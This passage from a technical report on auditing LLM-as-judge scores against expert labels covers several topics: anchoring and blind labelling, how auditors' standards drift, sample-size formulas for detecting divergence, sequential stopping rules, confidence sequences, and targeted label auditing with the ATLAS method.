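The concern about fatigue is reasonable, but the safeguard provides independence, not blinding, because all five experts saw the score before they answered. When asked for a yes or no, an expert who would have scored an answer 3 out of 5 may well accept a 4 as defensible, so a judge that is consistently one point too generous could still get a high agreement rate. Yes-or-no answers also provide no residuals, so the team can't tell how large the errors are or whether they cancel.

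The team could have reduced the work by asking the experts for one blind overall score instead of five, and collecting the detailed scores on only a small random subset. Asking for agreement is still useful, since an expert who rejects a score after reading the argument for it has probably found a real error. But it works better for collecting examples of failure than for showing that failures are rare.

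### Labelling first and revealing afterwards

A team can also get both kinds of information in sequence. The auditor first records a label without seeing the score. The software locks that label, then shows the auditor the score and explanation. The auditor may then enter a second label, with a reason for the change. The team uses the first label as the gold label for measuring divergence and the second to help find auditing mistakes.

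Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's conclusions from the start, and the other recorded provisional answers before seeing them. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. This suggests that labelling first need not take extra time, although the sample was small.

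Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists checked those carefully anyway. Fogliato and colleagues chose the X-rays on which experts disagreed most, so routine cases might show less anchoring. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, they detected no anchoring.

Participants who answered first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed. Answering first protects the first label but makes the second hard to interpret, since people may defend a wrong answer once they have committed to it. A changed label is useful evidence about the first if it corrects an oversight, but not if it defers to the judge. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, they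 cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

Revealing the scores after the whole batch is better than revealing them after each answer. Auditors who see the judge's verdicts as they work could learn its tendencies, and their later "blind" labels might then shift towards its verdicts. This effect may be slight, since in *Bias in the Loop* the accuracy of the first three AI readings had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven, but waiting until the end has no drawback.

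#### Reviewing only the disagreements

Teams with little expert time often send a second expert only the answers on which the auditor and the judge disagree. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this at the language-learning company Duolingo to label what short texts reveal about a speaker. Annotators worked independently before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection of labels and some of the disagreements, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

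The random selection is useful because reviewing only disagreements misses errors that the auditor and the judge share. Suppose that labels are pass or fail, and that the auditor and the judge are each wrong on 10% of answers, independently. They disagree on 18% of answers, which overstates the judge's error rate. If a second expert resolves every disagreement correctly, the judge's measured error rate is 9%, close to the true 10%. The remaining 1% are answers that both got wrong, which the expert didn't review because the two labels agreed. If the auditor and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the review misses more errors.

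If the second expert knows which label is the judge's and wrongly sides with it in 30% of the cases where it is mistaken, the measured error rate falls to 6.3%. The second expert should therefore see the two labels in random order, without knowing who gave which.

### How a tail-heavy sample shifts standards

Even when every score is hidden, auditors still see the overall mix of answers. Under the allocation that follows best-of-16 use, 244 of the 300 answers come from the top decile, and auditors may adjust their standards to what they keep seeing.

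The clearest evidence comes from *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), which used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The original screening radiologists, reading mammograms from an ordinary population in which cancer is uncommon, had caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Three radiologists who read the cancer-enriched set caught 81% of the cancers and cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

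Nobody had told the new readers how many cancers to expect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that they gradually realised the proportion was high and subconsciously became more inclined to raise an alarm. It may also have mattered that the new readers had no earlier images or medical histories and that their false alarms had no consequences for patients. Still, the result suggests that keeping the sample's composition secret isn't enough to prevent such a shift.

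The same radiologists read the set again six weeks later with an AI system's findings, and they caught 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. Both figures had moved towards the AI's. An earlier study had set the AI's alarm threshold to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. Showing auditors the proxy score might steady their standards in the same way, but the proxy would then partly determine those standards.

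In an audit of high scores, this effect could raise or lower the labels. Auditors who see mostly good answers may come to expect them and pass borderline ones, as the radiologists came to expect cancer. They may also compare each answer with its neighbours and mark down one that would have looked good among average answers. If the effect raises labels by 0.05, a true shift of −0.20 in the top decile appears as −0.15, and if it lowers them by 0.05, the shift appears as −0.25.

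Shuffling the queue helps with part of this. If auditors label the top decile in one session and everything else in another, the full 0.05 enters the contrast between the high tail and the rest. When the answers arrive in random order, auditors apply the same standard to both groups, so the error largely cancels out of the contrast, though it still affects each group's mean residual. Shuffling also spreads the effects of fatigue evenly over the score range.

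Mixing in lower-scoring answers reduces the shift itself. With 100 labels in the top decile and 200 spread over the other nine, only a third of the queue comes from the high tail. A similar split gave better precision in the earlier calculations, so these 200 labels also improve the estimate. A team that wants to use nearly all its labels on the tail could still include a few dozen lower-scoring answers, though it isn't known how many are needed to keep auditors' standards steady.

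Each auditor should get the same mix of strata. If one auditor labels the top decile and a colleague who is 0.10 stricter labels the rest, the contrast between the two groups is wrong by 0.10 however many labels they produce. If they split every stratum evenly, the difference in strictness cancels. To compare one audit with the next, the team can also include the same set of old answers in both, unmarked. If the average label on those answers changes, the auditors' standards have probably shifted, and the team shouldn't attribute a similar change in the residuals to the proxy.

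## How many labels detect a divergence of a given size

The number of labels an audit needs depends on its false alarm rate, its power, the standard deviation of the residuals and the smallest divergence the team wants to detect. Most teams use the conventional 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, and they can estimate the standard deviation from earlier audits. The smallest divergence worth detecting depends on how the team uses the scores.

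### The formula

An audit reports a divergence when the mean residual is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true divergence is d, repeated audits give mean residuals that scatter around d, and 80% of them fall on the far side of a point 0.84 standard errors short of d. For 80% power, that point has to sit exactly on the reporting threshold, so

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error.

The standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. Solving for n gives

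n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² = 7.85 × σ² / d².

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the audit requires about a third more labels. For a one-sided test, 1.64 replaces 1.96, and the audit requires about a fifth fewer.

In the running example, the overall mean residual is −0.02 and σ is 0.306, so detecting the fault from the overall mean takes 7.85 × 0.0936 / 0.0004, or about 1,800 random labels. In the top decile, the mean residual is −0.20 and σ is 0.3, so testing that decile directly takes 7.85 × 0.09 / 0.04, or about 18 labels.

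The figure of 18 is slightly too low because the team has to estimate σ from the same few labels. The usual correction, a t-test, raises the number to about 20. With fewer labels than that, the methods become unreliable. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports no statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, a cutoff based only loosely on simulations.

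A team with a fixed budget can turn the formula round to get the minimum detectable divergence, which is 2.80 × the standard error. These are the figures for 300 labels in the running example, with the labels outside the top decile spread evenly over the other nine:

| Labels in top decile | Overall mean | Top decile | High tail against the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.048 | 0.153 | 0.162 |
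| 100 | 0.054 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.069 | 0.097 |

All three designs would detect the shift of −0.20. None would reliably detect a shift of 0.05 in the top decile.

Detecting a small shift takes many labels even when the judge is good. The Mayo Clinic judge disagreed with the physicians on 85 of 1,285 answers, so its residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.26. Its mean residual of +0.012 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so those data don't establish that the judge is strict. Detecting a shift of that size would take about 3,800 labels.

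### What it costs to detect 0.05

The table shows the number of labels needed to deal with a divergence of 0.05 when σ is 0.3.

| Aim | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Detect it in the mean of one group | 283 |
| Detect it in the top decile, with proportional sampling of the pool | 2,830 in all |
| Detect it as a difference between two groups | 566 per group |
| Detect it in any of ten deciles, with a Bonferroni correction | 480 per decile, 4,800 in all |
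| Show that the mean is within ±0.05, if the true mean is zero | 309 |

Proportional sampling puts only a tenth of the labels in the top decile, so collecting the 283 needed there means collecting another 2,547 from the other deciles.

Comparing two groups takes twice as many labels per group because both means have sampling error. An old audit can therefore be too small to serve as a baseline. If January's audit had 283 labels, its standard error alone is about as large as the comparison's can be, so June's audit could label the whole pool and still not have 80% power to detect a change of 0.05. A team that expects to monitor changes should make its first audit larger than it would otherwise need to be.

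The Bonferroni correction adds fairly few labels compared with having to label every group. Testing ten deciles at 0.5% each raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the number of labels per decile by 70%. Even with 100 groups, each group would need only 2.4 times as many labels as a single test. For the larger fault in the running example, a team that already suspects the top decile needs 18 labels, while a search of all ten deciles needs 30 per decile, or 300 in all.

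An equivalence test has to succeed against both margins. If the true mean is zero, 80% power overall means each of the two tests may fail only 10% of the time, so the formula becomes (1.64 + 1.28)² × σ² / δ². The resulting figure of 309 labels is optimistic, since few proxies have a mean residual of exactly zero. If the true mean is 0.02, it is only 0.03 from the nearer margin, and the required number of labels doubles to about 620.

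Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. If σ is 0.3, the minimum detectable divergence is 0.12 with 50 labels and 0.06 with 200. Their Bonferroni correction for four policies raises these to 0.14 and 0.07. This is ample for detecting a failure like the −0.31 they found, but not for a team whose decisions depend on differences of two or three hundredths. Even 200 labels are too few for the check by decile that they suggest for finer guarantees. Each decile would get 20 labels, and after correcting for ten tests, the audit would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.25 or more.

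All these calculations assume that the auditors label without seeing the proxy score, since anchoring would shrink the divergence they are trying to detect.

### Failures that should almost never happen

A shift in the mean is the wrong target when the concern is a rare, serious failure, such as dangerous medical advice in an answer that the proxy scored highly. The team then wants an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability that n random labels contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The team can rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence when this probability is below 5%, which requires

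n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

For a rate of 5%, that is 59 labels without a failure. For a rate of 1%, it is 299.

The limit applies only to the group the labels came from. If 300 random labels from the whole pool are all clean, the team has ruled out an overall failure rate of 1% or more. But only about 30 of those labels come from the top decile, where the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

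A good proxy can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 1%, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of containing at least one failure, and the team then can't rule out a rate of 5%. For an 80% chance of a clean sample, the true rate must be below about 0.4%. A team can plan a larger sample that tolerates one failure, which takes 93 labels for a 5% limit and 473 for a 1% limit. It has to choose this plan before labelling, because extending the sample from 59 to 93 after finding a failure is a second look at the data, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

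Auditor errors matter more here than in a test of the mean. If auditors miss a fifth of the failures, a true failure rate of 5% looks like 4%, and ruling it out takes 74 clean labels instead of 59. If they wrongly fail 2% of good answers, even a flawless group of answers has a 30% chance of passing a 59-label test. A second auditor should therefore check every reported failure to correct false alarms, and a random share of the passes to look for missed failures.

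### Auditor noise and repeat ratings

Part of the spread in the residuals comes from the auditors. If σ(item)² is the variance that would remain with perfectly consistent labels, σ(noise)² is the variance of one auditor's random error, and m auditors rate each answer independently, the variance of the averaged residual is

σ(item)² + σ(noise)² / m.

Suppose two auditors' ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.7. About 30% of the variance in the ratings is then noise. In the running example that is about 0.04, or nearly half the residual variance of 0.09. Detecting a mean shift of 0.05 would take:

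| Ratings per answer | Answers | Ratings in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 283 | 283 |
| 2 | 220 | 440 |
| 4 | 189 | 756 |

Rating each answer more than once reduces the number of answers needed but increases the total number of ratings. This holds however noisy the auditors are, because rating a new answer averages out both the variation between answers and the auditors' noise, while rating the same answer again averages out only the noise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, cite an earlier paper by two of them whose title gives similar advice for comparing classifiers, "Don't label twice: Quantity beats quality". A team should still have two auditors rate a small subset of answers, perhaps 50, because otherwise it can't tell how large the noise is.

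The noise can be very small. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the ratings of any two people correlated at 0.967 on average. At that level, noise would account for about 5% of the residual variance in the running example, so removing it would save about 14 of the 283 labels. The study also reports a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine raters, but an audit with one rating per answer should plan with the pairwise figure of 0.967.

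Repeat ratings are more useful for pass/fail labels, where random errors don't cancel. If an auditor gets a random 10% of labels wrong, a true pass rate of 95% is measured as 86%, because there are far more passes than failures to mislabel. Labeling more answers would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 86%. Taking the majority vote of three independent auditors lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8% and raises the measured pass rate to about 92.5%.

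Differences in strictness are harder to average out. Suppose the team hires three auditors from a profession whose members differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average strictness of the three has a standard error of 0.029, however many answers they label, whereas the sampling error from 283 labels is 0.018. If the team ignores this, a proxy that matches the profession perfectly on average would trigger a false alarm about 30% of the time, or about 14% with ten auditors. The team can avoid the problem by limiting its claim to the judgment of these three people. To make a claim about experts in general, it needs more auditors as well as more labels.

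### Several answers to one prompt

The formula assumes that each label provides independent information. Answers to the same prompt often share errors, for instance because the judge misunderstands the question. If the team labels m answers to each prompt and their residuals have a correlation of r, the number of labels has to rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With four answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 1.9. Detecting a shift of 0.05 then takes about 540 labels on 135 prompts instead of 283 labels on 283 prompts. A team that labelled only 283 answers, four per prompt, and treated them as independent would have a false alarm rate of about 16%.

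The same applies to answers from one user or one conversation. The 1,285 exchanges at the Mayo Clinic came from only 112 patients, or about 11 each. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one patient's residuals would raise the number of labels needed by about 50%.

Clustering is rarely a problem when the team draws individual answers at random from a large pool. If the 100,000 answers in the running example were 16 answers to each of 6,250 prompts, few of the answers in a random sample of 300 would share a prompt, and the factor would be about 1.01. Clustering becomes a problem when the team draws whole prompts and labels every answer to each one. The simplest solution is to label one answer per prompt. If that isn't possible, the team can calculate the standard error from prompt averages, or resample whole prompts as Landesberg and Narayan do.

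An audit that compares two systems needs fewer labels if both answer the same prompts, because the part of the residual that comes from the prompt cancels in the difference. If the two systems' residuals have a correlation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 396 prompts, each answered once by each system, instead of 566 separate prompts per system.

Running the model or the judge again on the same prompt doesn't create new items either. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) therefore keeps all repetitions of a benchmark question in one cluster.

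### Intervals that assume less

So far the calculations have assumed that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation when there are many labels and the residuals aren't mostly zero. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives an interval that holds for any sample size and any distribution, as long as the values have known limits. Residuals lie between −1 and 1. For a stratified sample with shares W(b) and n(b) labels in each band, the 95% interval extends on each side by

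√(2 × log(2/0.05) × sum of W(b)² / n(b)).

This formula doesn't use the standard deviations, so the interval doesn't narrow when the residuals vary little. In the running example, with 30 labels per decile, the interval for the overall mean is ±0.157, compared with ±0.034 for the normal interval. For the top decile alone it is ±0.50, so a shift of −0.20 would go unnoticed. Detecting that shift 80% of the time would take about 220 labels in the decile instead of 18.

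The team can get by with fewer labels if it uses the proxy scores. It knows the band's average proxy score exactly, so it only has to estimate the average gold label, which lies between 0 and 1. Halving the range halves the width of the interval, and the number of labels needed falls from about 220 to 65.

Opoku and Banahene report both a normal and a distribution-free interval. Their audit tests whether a model benefits from having seen the original wording of benchmark questions, by comparing its accuracy on that wording with its accuracy on rewritten versions. In a simulation with 400 sampled questions, the normal interval extended 0.032 on each side and contained the true value 95.1% of the time, while the distribution-free interval extended 0.136 on each side and contained it every time.

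The normal interval did worse in small samples where most questions showed no gap. Its coverage was 91.3% in the worst case they calculated exactly, with 50 questions from a pool of 1,000. They therefore rely on the distribution-free interval when an audit has fewer than 200 questions, or fewer than 30 with a non-zero gap.

That rule greatly reduces power. When an advantage of ten percentage points was planted in resampled data from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an audit of 200 questions detected it 95% of the time, and an audit of 100 never did. Most of that drop comes from switching intervals, since halving the sample would otherwise raise the minimum detectable divergence by only about 40%. For graded labels with plenty of variation, raising coverage from 91% to 95% does not seem worth losing all power. But the normal interval's coverage can be far worse when errors are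 very rare. In the accounting samples, the true error was above the upper limit almost half the time. For pass/fail labels in a single band, an interval based on the binomial distribution avoids both the loss of power and the poor coverage. The calculation for 59 clean labels is the simplest case.

### Estimating the average gold label

An audit needs enough labels to detect errors in the proxy. Many evaluations instead use the proxy to estimate the average gold label precisely with fewer gold labels. Sample-size advice for one aim can be badly wrong for the other.

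Kim addresses the second aim. Suppose a study would need n* human ratings if it had no judge. It instead collects judge ratings for N items and human ratings for a random n of them, then applies a score-based correction. Let R² be the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. The corrected estimate is as precise as n* human ratings when

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n.

In Kim's main example, n* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items. Then 0.005 = 0.00035 + 0.3/n, so n is 64.5, and 65 human ratings combined with the judge's ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. With only 400 judge ratings, the study would need 93 human ratings.

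As the number of judge ratings (N) grows, the number of human ratings needed (n) approaches a floor of n* × (1 − R²). The floor is 60 here, so going beyond 2,000 judge ratings could save at most five more human ratings. A weak judge saves few human ratings, however large N is. When n* is 100, doubling the judge ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings from 95 to about 92 if R² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 if R² is 0.8.

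The design depends on a good estimate of R². If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 human ratings are equivalent to only 126. Planning for 0.5 would require 106 human ratings. Kim recommends using a deliberately low value and notes that the method doesn't deal with inconsistent human raters.

Kim also works out a design with two strata of 500 items, where R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 human ratings, the smallest design takes 94, with 33 from the stratum the judge predicts well and 61 from the other. Sampling both strata at the same rate would take about 102, so unequal rates reduce the number of ratings by about 8%. Kim instead compares the smallest design with one that takes 150 from the well-predicted stratum and 45 from the other, more than twice as many in all. That design is a poor benchmark because it puts most of the ratings where they are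 least useful.

These 65 ratings would make a weak audit. Suppose gold labels have a standard deviation of 0.364, as in the running example, and the better judge leaves residuals with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 65 ratings then estimate the average gold label with a standard error of about 0.026. As a test of the judge, they can detect an overall shift of about 0.07. But each decile gets only six or seven ratings, so the smallest shift they could reliably detect in the top decile is at least 0.22. The estimate of the average remains valid even if the judge is badly wrong in that decile, so a study can succeed at Kim's task and still miss the fault.

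#### A limit on the savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail scores, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. This is the same limit as Kim's floor. They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's success rate, so in that case the judge can at most halve the number of labels.

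A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time may still save few labels. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts, as many as there are bad answers. If it passes 50 bad answers and fails 50 good ones, ρ² is 0.20, and the judge saves at most a fifth of the labels. If it instead catches every bad answer but fails 100 good ones, ρ² is 0.44.

The biased judge saves more labels, even though it under-rates the pool by 0.10 on average and the other judge has a mean residual of zero. The correction removes a constant bias without extra labels, so label savings depend on correlation and don't measure the size of the divergence. A judge that passes a random 90% of these answers saves no labels, even though its mean residual is zero and it agrees with the experts 82% of the time.

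Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings on two benchmarks, using models from 2023 and 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the savings factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above two for a model about five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

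The limit rises when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit becomes a factor of eight. Newer judges may save more labels on older or smaller models, but a team evaluating a model as good as its judge shouldn't expect to save more than half its labels.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. By the formula above, those values correspond to savings of at most 40% and 20%. Kim is more willing to use weak judges, since even a small saving is a net gain if judge ratings cost almost nothing. But the team also has to estimate how much weight to give the judge, and with only a few dozen human labels, errors in that estimate can cancel a small saving.

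The choice of correction can matter more than the number of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* identifies conditions in which correcting pass/fail verdicts with the judge's error rates is more reliable than using human labels alone. Landesberg and Narayan compared an error-rate correction of this kind with their own method, which uses the judge's continuous scores, on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers. With the same labels, the 95% intervals were ±0.135 for the error-rate method and ±0.015 for theirs. But when they deliberately skewed the labelled sample to 30% or 70% wins instead of about half, their method was off by 0.14, while the error-rate method stayed nearly unbiased. A random sample with known inclusion probabilities avoids that problem.

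#### Estimating agreement

Some teams want to measure how well a judge agrees with experts, usually to compare the result with a threshold. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, derives a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate the *intraclass correlation* within a chosen distance of its true value with a chosen probability. This measure of agreement is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The bound assumes normally distributed scores, a fairly large sample and a true value not too close to 1.

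Under similar assumptions, a standard approximation for the standard error of the intraclass correlation (ICC) between one judge and one expert is (1 − ICC²)/√n, where n is the number of labels. If the true ICC is 0.7, estimating it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 100 labels, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 400.

Measuring agreement is an inefficient way to look for a fault in one part of the score range. In the running example, detecting the drop in correlation from 0.61 to 0.55 would take about 950 labels, even if the team knew the fault-free correlation exactly. Testing the top decile directly would take about 20.

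*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which items experts label. The method draws 20 random subsets of the items and measures how well the judge agrees with several other LLMs on each. Experts then label the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the full set. Across 75 combinations of dataset, rating criterion and judge, the method needed on average 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same error. In a medical example, 25 labels chosen this way were as effective as 50 chosen at random, which would save about $1,040 if experts are paid $500 an hour.

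The method's advantage is less dependable in any one study. It came closer to the truth than random selection in 54% of individual trials, and in only 47% to 53% of trials with 50 labels, depending on the measure of agreement. It also does not give unbiased estimates. Audits call for further caution because the method relies on other LLMs to identify representative samples, and those LLMs may share the errors the experts are meant to find.

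## Stopping an audit early

Fixing the sample size in advance can waste experts' time. Detecting a shift of 0.05 in the top decile takes about 280 labels from that decile, but if the shift is really −0.20, 20 or 30 are usually enough. Auditors may take weeks to work through a queue, so a team may be tempted to test the labels as they arrive and stop at the first significant result.

Each extra test at 5% is another chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time. In an audit, later tests reuse the earlier labels, so the increase is smaller, but with five equally spaced looks the rate is still 14%. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is eventually certain. The first three columns below come from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The last two apply his sample sizes to a shift of 0.05 in the running example's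 top decile, with 90% power.

| Looks | False alarm rate, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the overall rate at 5% | Maximum labels | Average labels if the shift is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 378 | 378 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% | 416 | 293 |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% | 456 | 259 |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% | 482 | 252 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% | 502 | 252 |

### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

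A *group-sequential test* fixes the number of looks in advance and applies a stricter threshold at each one. Pocock's version uses the same significance level at every look, shown in the third column. With five looks, the audit stops when the mean residual is more than 2.41 standard errors from zero, instead of the 1.96 used for a single look.

The five-look plan needs 31% fewer labels on average than a single test if the shift is real. If there is no shift, it usually runs to its maximum, which is 21% more labels than the single test. One look halfway through gives about 70% of the saving, and more than five looks would save almost nothing further.

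O'Brien and Fleming's version is very strict at first and relaxes later. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives the threshold at look j of K as c × √(K/j). For five looks, c is 2.04, so the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors. The last is close to the usual 1.96, so the maximum sample is only about 3% larger than for a single test. This suits a team that expects to use most of its labels but wants to be able to stop early if the proxy is badly wrong.

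### The sequential probability ratio test

With Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the team can check the results after every label. The team first chooses two hypotheses, such as a shift of −0.20 in the top decile and no shift. After each label, it calculates the ratio of the probability of all labels so far under the first hypothesis to their probability under the second. If residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, a residual of −0.20 multiplies this ratio by 1.25, and a residual of zero multiplies it by 0.80.

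For 80% power and a 2.5% false alarm rate in the direction of the shift, the team reports a shift when the likelihood ratio rises above 32 and no shift when it falls below 0.205. This takes about 14 labels on average if there is a shift and about 8 if there isn't, compared with 18 for a fixed sample. But the test only distinguishes between no shift and a shift of the specified size. It doesn't give an interval for the size of the shift or limit the number of labels.

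### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each number of labels, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore check the interval after every label and stop at any time. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) derives such intervals as a generalisation of Wald's test.

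Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give a version that needs only the mean and standard deviation of the labels so far. After t labels with standard deviation s, the interval extends on each side of the mean by

s × √( 2(tρ² + 1) / (t²ρ²) × log( √(tρ² + 1) / α ) ).

Here α is 0.05 for 95% coverage. The team chooses the constant ρ in advance, which sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. With s = 0.3 and ρ² = 0.4, which suits about 20 labels, the half-widths for the top decile are:

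| Tail labels | Ordinary interval at a fixed size | Confidence sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.186 | 0.292 |
| 21 | 0.128 | 0.199 |
| 30 | 0.107 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.095 |

The audit reports a divergence once the interval excludes zero. If the shift is −0.20, at least half of audits stop by label 21, where the half-width first drops below 0.20, and at least 80% stop by label 35. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and a standard deviation estimated from a handful of labels can be far too small, so it would be sensible to wait for about 20 labels before checking the interval.

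At 95% coverage, these intervals are at least 55% wider than ordinary ones, whatever the value of ρ. Matching the width of an ordinary interval takes at least 2.4 times as many labels. To detect a shift of 0.05 with 80% power, the team would have to plan for about 540 tail labels instead of 283. The team would be unlikely to save any labels if the shift really were 0.05. With the same plan (ρ² = 0.015), the audit would typically end at about label 40 if the shift were −0.20.

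Part of the extra width is needed only to keep the intervals valid at sample sizes the team will never reach. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) drops the guarantee beyond a planned maximum sample size. If the team checks the results only between 30 and 300 labels, the paper's intervals would be about 45% wider than ordinary ones.

If the team can keep to a schedule, a group-sequential test is more powerful than a method that allows stopping at any point. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a medical trial with 20 evenly spaced looks at the data. The group-sequential test detected the effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the method that allows stopping at any point. Under continuous monitoring, the group-sequential test detected the effect less often than the other method.

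### Auditing the labels that matter most

If the team can check the results after each label, it can use them to choose the next item. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ATLAS. Its main case is 33,403 camera-trap records of wildlife in Kenya, of a kind that can determine conservation payments to landowners. The submitted species labels implied a diversity score of 8.16, which experts' corrections reduced to 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion may inflate such a score a lot, while confusing two common species may hardly change it.

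In this report's terms, the submitted label is the proxy and the expert's label is the gold label. A *downstream score* is any number computed from the corrected labels, such as the share of records with a wrong label. In the simplest case, each record contributes between 0 and 1 to it. ATLAS repeats four steps:

1. It predicts from the labels so far how experts would label the unaudited records in each stratum, and computes the downstream score from those predictions.
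2. It picks a stratum at random with a known probability π, then picks a random unaudited record from it for an expert to label.
3. It corrects the predicted score: Z = predicted score + (M / (N × π)) × (actual contribution − predicted contribution), where M is the number of unaudited records in the stratum and N the number of records in all.
4. It uses Z to rule out values of the true score.

The third step is a score-based correction, so Z is right on average even if the predictions are bad. The fourth step works like a series of bets. For each candidate value m, two imaginary gamblers start with one unit of money each. One bets that the true score is higher than m, and the other bets that it is lower. If m is the true score, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever reaching 44 units. ATLAS discards m if either gambler reaches 44 units. The remaining values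 form a confidence sequence with 95.5% coverage.

Lin and colleagues make no assumption about how many unaudited labels are wrong. Because every contribution has known limits, they can compute the most extreme possible Z before each label and keep the bets small enough that the bettor's wealth never becomes negative.

#### Scores that aren't simple averages

The diversity score needs more work because each record's effect on it depends on all the other records. The score is the exponential of the entropy, H = sum of p × log(1/p), where p is each species' true share of the records. For the upper limit, Lin and colleagues replace the share inside the logarithm with a guess, q. The sum of p × log(1/q) is never below H, and each record contributes a fixed amount to it, log(1/q) for its species. For example, if two species have true shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the diversity is 1.38. Guesses of 0.8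 and 0.2 give an upper limit of 1.44, before allowing for sampling error.

The lower limit on diversity is harder to establish because the method has to rule out every mix of species that has diversity at or below that limit and is still compatible with the labels so far.

#### Choosing the next stratum

For the share of wrong labels, the probability of picking stratum g is

π(g) = 0.3 × M(g) / (sum of M) + 0.7 × M(g) × σ(g) / (sum of M × σ),

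where σ(g) is the predicted standard deviation of the contributions in the stratum. The second term is Neyman allocation with predicted spreads. The first is a floor that guarantees every stratum at least 30% of its proportional share. In the running example, that floor would let the top decile's share fall to 3% of the labels, so a team worried about high scores should set a higher one there.

Lin and colleagues tested this on four datasets that already had corrected labels. The table shows the median number of labels needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points.

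| Data | ATLAS | ATLAS, random records | Earlier confidence sequence | Fixed random sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenyan wildlife | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (photographs) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (photographs) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in news text) | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

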